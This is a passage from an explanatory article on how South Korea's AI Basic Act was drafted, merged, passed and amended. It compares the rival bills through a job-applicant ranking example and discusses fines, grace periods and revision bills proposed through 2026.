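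The same Framework Act is also a reason to be sceptical about leaving the details until later, which is a sensible response to early uncertainty only if somebody eventually writes them. Article 60 lets the science minister set minimum safety measures for intelligent technology, including access logs and emergency shutdown, but Chang and colleagues found no sign that the ministry had ever announced any. The interior ministry published a draft guide to AI in the public sector in April 2021 and had still not adopted it by the end of 2024.

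### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Chang and colleagues complain that South Korean public institutions have adopted AI recruitment systems without properly assessing their risks or performance. To see what the bills would have changed, suppose a bank buys software to rank 2,000 job applications, and its recruiters read only the top 200. An applicant ranked 900th suspects that the software marks people down for gaps in employment.

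**Jeong's bill** names hiring as a high-risk area, so the developer would have the six duties, including risk management, human supervision and explaining the results as far as technically feasible. It is less clear whether the bank would have these duties too, because it could be a business, a user or both, like the hospital with its diagnostic software. If the bank is only a user, the developer's advance notice and user protection plan would be for its benefit.

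The applicant could ask for an explanation but would have no right to one. A developer that had never prepared a way to explain the ranking would face no penalty, and Jeong's bill doesn't even let the minister recommend that it comply.

**Hwang's bill** also lists hiring. In the 2023 text, however, a presidential decree must still select which AI in the listed fields is high-risk, so the software would be covered only if the decree included it. The developer would then have to keep records and provide for human supervision, among other things. The compulsory risk assessment could ignore the employment gaps, because they do not concern life or physical safety. If the bank counted as a business providing a service with AI, it would have to monitor the software and notify users.

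If the applicant counts as a user, they could demand an explanation, object to the ranking or refuse it, and request the data behind it. If the bank refused to provide the data, the applicant could seek an order, and could also apply for mediation. But the applicant may not count as a user, because the bank chose and uses the software and the applicant only sent in a form. Someone who had taken an online interview run by the software would have a better argument, although it would be strange for the right to depend on that.

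Hwang's bill sets no penalty for a breach either. The 2023 text does make businesses liable for damage a breach causes users, though a business can escape or reduce its liability by proving it was not at fault. Even if Hwang kept this clause, an applicant ranked 900th would struggle to show that a fair ranking would have led to a job.

Kwon's bill would impose no high-risk duties on either company until a decree named hiring software as high-risk. The software would then come under the bill's rules for high-risk AI, which include testing and certification. The bill includes principles against discrimination and for transparency, but it would give the applicant no right to an explanation and set no penalty for breaching the high-risk duties.

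The outcome would be very different if the government put the software on the prohibited list, because using it would then be punishable. Suppose the software also judged applicants' emotions from their faces during a video interview. The EU's ban on most emotion recognition at work is meant to stop this practice, and a Korean decree could ban it too. Nobody could tell from Kwon's bill whether a decree would do so.

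The applicant might have done better under existing privacy law. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 15 March 2024 according to the law firm Hwawoo, lets people refuse a fully automated decision that seriously affects their rights or duties, or demand an explanation of it. The bank would reply that its recruiters made the final choice, but no recruiter read the 900th application, so the applicant would have a fair case that the software alone made the decision.

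## The ministry's position and the merger into one bill

The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted the Assembly to quickly pass an AI law with few obligations. Yoo (2024) interviewed the second vice minister, Kang Do-hyun, for *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* in July 2024, when six of the nineteen bills were pending. Kang argued that the government needs a statute for every policy it carries out. "This artificial intelligence law is not a law for regulation," Kang said, adding that its few rules would be nothing like the European Union's. But Kang said the country also had to protect users and people affected by the technology.

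Most of the evidence about the ministry's position on penalties comes from its critics. In October 2024 the four civil-society groups (민변 디지털정보위원회, 정보인권연구소, 진보네트워크센터 and 참여연대) wrote that the ministry wanted minimal regulation at this early stage and social agreement before any penalties. That fits what Kang told MLex, but the groups were arguing against the ministry and did not explain what the ministry meant by social agreement. It could have meant a long public debate or just a deal between the main parties.

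It is also unclear whether the ministry favoured a particular bill. Kang expected a presidential AI committee and a safety institute by the end of the year, and of the six bills then pending, only Ahn Cheol-soo's and Jeong Jeom-sig's provided for both. The ministry had also supported the combined text of 2023, which both bills resemble. But the president had already promised the committee, and the institute followed from an international commitment in May, so Ahn and Jeong may simply have written the government's plans into their bills.

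### The September hearing

The committee held its public hearing on 24 September 2024. Some accounts give the date as the 25th, but The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* puts it on a Tuesday, which was the 24th.

Most of the advice was in line with the ministry's position. Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG's AI research institute, recommended a minimal set of standards that lawmakers could amend as public discussion continued. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, wanted the law to contain only principles that apply to every sector, with separate rules for each field. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, one of the four groups, disagreed and said the law needed effective enforcement measures.

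Bae became science minister in 2025 and so took charge of implementing the law. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee, called for a single bill at the hearing.

### From the party agreement to the committee's vote

The policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on the AI law on 13 November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. At least three of the nineteen bills arrived between then and 21 November, when the subcommittee approved the merged text.

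The subcommittee left out the ban on certain types of AI because companies feared excessive regulation. Kwon Chil-seung's draft didn't list the banned types, which probably also made a ban harder to adopt, since members who wanted one would have had to write the list themselves in a few days.

At the same sitting, the subcommittee voted to repeal a law on mobile phone subsidies. The parties disagreed about what should replace it, and the ruling party's Park Chung-kwon complained that the replacement was stricter than the old law. The AI bill seems to have caused much less disagreement.

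The full committee approved the merged bill on 26 November. A week later, MyDaily reported complaints from both sides. Civil-society groups said one or two rounds of review were not enough for a new law. Companies said they could not tell which products were high-impact, and worried about the cost of labelling AI output. They feared a third layer of regulation if the broadcasting regulator's planned law on AI users also passed.

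The Judiciary Committee was due to vote on 9 December and the plenary on the 10th. President Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December, and the Assembly impeached him on the 14th. The two votes took place on 17 and 26 December instead, presumably because of the crisis.

### The Judiciary Committee and the plenary

Judiciary Committee members agreed that the law should pass promptly, but The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports three disputes.

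The most serious concern was about defence. Article 4 exempts AI developed or used for defence or national security, and leaves it to a presidential decree to define which AI qualifies. Kim Yong-min, a Democrat, said this could exclude almost anything. Kim pointed out that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the recent "insurrection", and asked whether the exemption would allow AI to be used that way. Kim also suggested treating defence AI as high-impact. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that this was a basic law, and that the Assembly could pass a separate law on defence if it needed one.

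Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to the ministry's new power to conduct fact-finding investigations because the original bills did not contain it. A committee alternative may add new content, so the objection was about good practice. It was still fair, because the power mattered a great deal to companies and was added to the text after the September hearing.

The third dispute was between two ministries. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for a clause requiring companies to disclose a list of the data they used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun, a Democrat, called this unacceptable and unnecessary, since the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Yoo Sang-im said the acting president, Han Duck-soo, had settled the matter that morning, and that Jeong had not followed the proper hierarchy.

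The bill passed without any of these changes. The Judiciary Committee's narrow remit gave it little scope to consider Park's objection or the copyright clause. Kim Yong-min had a stronger case for being heard, because the remit covered the constitutional limit on decrees.

In the plenary, 260 of 264 lawmakers voted for the bill, according to Andrews's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect a year later.

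Ahn still thought this was slow, and in July 2026 told The Asia Business Daily that the committee's quarrels over broadcasting had kept South Korea from legislating before the EU. If so, this happened in the previous Assembly, because the EU had nearly finished its law when the new Assembly opened.

### What the merged bill took from the others

The merged bill has Jeong's title with the word "Basic" added. Its list of regulated fields is also close to Jeong's, though it includes digital medical products, which only Ahn's bill listed among the first eleven. The table's middle column covers those eleven bills unless it names a later one. Article numbers refer to the merged bill.

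| Point | In the bills | In the merged bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main regulated category | High-risk-area AI in most; "high-risk AI" in Kwon's and Hwang's; high-impact AI in Lee Hae-min's later bill | High-impact AI (Art. 2) |
| Developers and businesses that use AI | Separate in Ahn's, Kwon's, Hwang's and Kim Woo-young's | Separate (Art. 2) |
| Duties for high-risk or high-impact AI | Six in Jeong's, with close equivalents in seven others | Almost the same six (Art. 34) |
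| Prohibited AI | Kwon's only | No ban |
| Permit first, regulate later | Kim Sung-won's and Kim Woo-young's | No such article |
| Notices and labels for generative AI | Six bills | Both, plus labels for deepfakes (Art. 31) |
| Compute-based safety duty | Jeong's, for generative AI | Kept, and no longer limited to generative AI (Art. 32) |
| Impact assessment | Lee Hoon-ki's, as a duty to try | Still a duty to try (Art. 35) |
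| Individual rights | Hwang's: explanation, objection, refusal and data | Explanation only (Art. 3) |
| National AI Committee | Under the president in five, the prime minister in five | Under the president (Art. 7) |
| AI Safety Institute | Ahn's and Jeong's | Legal basis (Art. 12) |
| Industry association | Ahn's, Jo's and Kim Sung-won's | Legal basis (Art. 26) |
| Fact-finding investigations | None, according to Park Jun-tae | Ministry may investigate (Art. 40) |
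| Fines for breaching duties on high-risk or generative AI | None | Up to 30 million won (Art. 43) |

The change from "high-risk-area" to "high-impact" was substantive. The appointment-booking system that Jeong's health-care item arguably covered would probably be exempt under the merged bill, because it does not seriously affect anyone's life, safety or basic rights. The four groups had asked for this kind of distinction. Lee Hae-min's bill used "high-impact" ten days before the subcommittee voted, so Lee is the most likely source of the word, though the ministry or the committee's staff could already have been using it.

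The groups got some other things they had asked for. The merged bill keeps the old, broad definition of AI but adds a definition of an "AI system" that is close to the OECD's. It also defines developers separately from businesses that use AI, and applies the compute-based duty more widely than Jeong had proposed. Companies above the threshold must also send the ministry the results of their safety work.

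The groups got less on impact assessments. Businesses offering high-impact AI only have to try to have its effect on basic rights assessed beforehand. But public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed, so companies that sell to the government have a commercial reason to get an assessment.

Article 3 lets people affected by AI ask for an explanation, as far as one is technically and reasonably possible. The applicant whom the hiring software ranked 900th could therefore ask the bank to explain the ranking but could not refuse it, and the bank would face no fine for ignoring the request.

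### Which breaches lead to a fine

According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* and Shin & Kim, the ministry can fine a company directly for two breaches. For the others, it must first order the company to stop or correct the breach, and can fine the company only if it disobeys.

| Breach | When the ministry can fine |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | At once |
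| Not appointing a representative in South Korea, for large foreign companies that must have one | At once |
| Not labelling the output of generative AI | After the company ignores an order |
| Not disclosing that a realistic image, sound or video is AI-generated | After the company ignores an order |
| Not carrying out the safety duties above the compute threshold, or not reporting the results | After the company ignores an order |
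| Not carrying out the duties for high-impact AI, such as risk management and human supervision | After the company ignores an order |
| Not trying to arrange an impact assessment, or not giving an explanation | Never |

A lender could run loan-screening software without human supervision for two years and pay no fine for that period, as long as it assigned a supervisor after the ministry found out. If it had supervised the software properly but forgotten to notify customers, the ministry could fine it immediately. This difference makes some sense, because officials can easily check whether a notice exists, while "risk management" is too vague to punish without first telling the company what to fix. But it also means the duties most likely to prevent harm have the weakest penalties.

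The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly 22,000 US dollars. That would matter to a small company, but a large one could treat it as a minor cost. The power to order a company to stop is probably more useful to a regulator.

The Ministry of Science and ICT had said that penalties needed social agreement, and the parties' deal may have met that condition. Even so, when the ministry published the draft enforcement decree in 2025, it promised a grace period of at least a year on fines, during which it would help companies comply. If the grace period runs from the day the Act took effect, the ministry will fine nobody before 22 January 2027.

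*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the decree makes the Act's regulation largely symbolic by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. That is fair for 2026, but the grace period will end, and companies that expect fines in 2027 have some reason to prepare.

### The Act since January 2026

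The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials presented it as the first law anywhere to set safety obligations for the most powerful AI (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The ministry had wanted as little regulation as possible, but it was now promoting this requirement, which had begun as Jeong's compute threshold.

The Assembly had already amended the Act on 30 December 2025, when it passed a text that merged nine revision bills. MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describes most of it as a legal basis for plans the government had already announced. The National AI Committee became the National AI Strategy Committee. According to Digital Today, the amendment also provides for AI research institutes and a start-up fund, and public bodies are to consider AI products first when making purchases. Officials whose AI purchases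 cause their institution a loss do not have to compensate it unless they acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

The amendment does more for people who have difficulty using AI than for people AI may harm. It requires the state to consider the first group's views and allows it to help with their costs. The draft decree described in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) defines this group broadly, including jobseekers, farmers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. Some of the amendment took effect with the Act, and the rest on 21 July 2026. On that day, Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that companies were still complaining about the criteria for high-impact AI, as they had in December 2024.

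Lawmakers introduced nine more revision bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Four came from sponsors of the 2024 bills, and some of them had changed direction:

- **Kim Sung-won**, whose 2024 bill had the lightest rules in its group, wanted the state to designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.
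- **Kim Woo-young** wanted to exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling rules.
- **Lee Hoon-ki** wanted the Act to say that developers may use training data that is not personal information.
- **Ahn Cheol-soo** wanted developers to add machine-readable labels, and the businesses using their AI to add labels that people can see.

Other proposals would extend the Act's protections. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wanted high-impact AI to include systems that assign work or manage staff, and Kim Hyun wanted companies to set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. By early August, seven of the nine bills had reached the Science and ICT Committee. Ahn thinks the Assembly should revise the Act at least once a year.

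The government has mostly continued to promote AI. On 13 October the Cabinet approved an amendment on training data. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) says the amendment will require projects that build such data with government money to share it through a public platform, AI Hub.

The defence law that Yoo Sang-im mentioned in December 2024 is still a plan. On 6 November 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee decided that ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee made an exception for defence and security, where it wants separate legislation because the Act does not apply.

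Less than four weeks later, researchers working with the media regulator presented an outline of another law, this one to protect users of AI services. It goes well beyond the AI Basic Act. According to iNews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026), it would prohibit companies from exploiting users' vulnerabilities, and punish violations with penalties linked to revenue and, in serious cases, criminal charges. If an AI agent caused harm by acting without the user's confirmation, the law would presume the company at fault.

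Companies at the presentation objected to overlapping regulation, as they had in 2024. The outline is meant to address this by adjusting duties that a company already meets under another law. It is still a proposal, and a prosecutor at the event expected the ministries to take years just to agree with each other.
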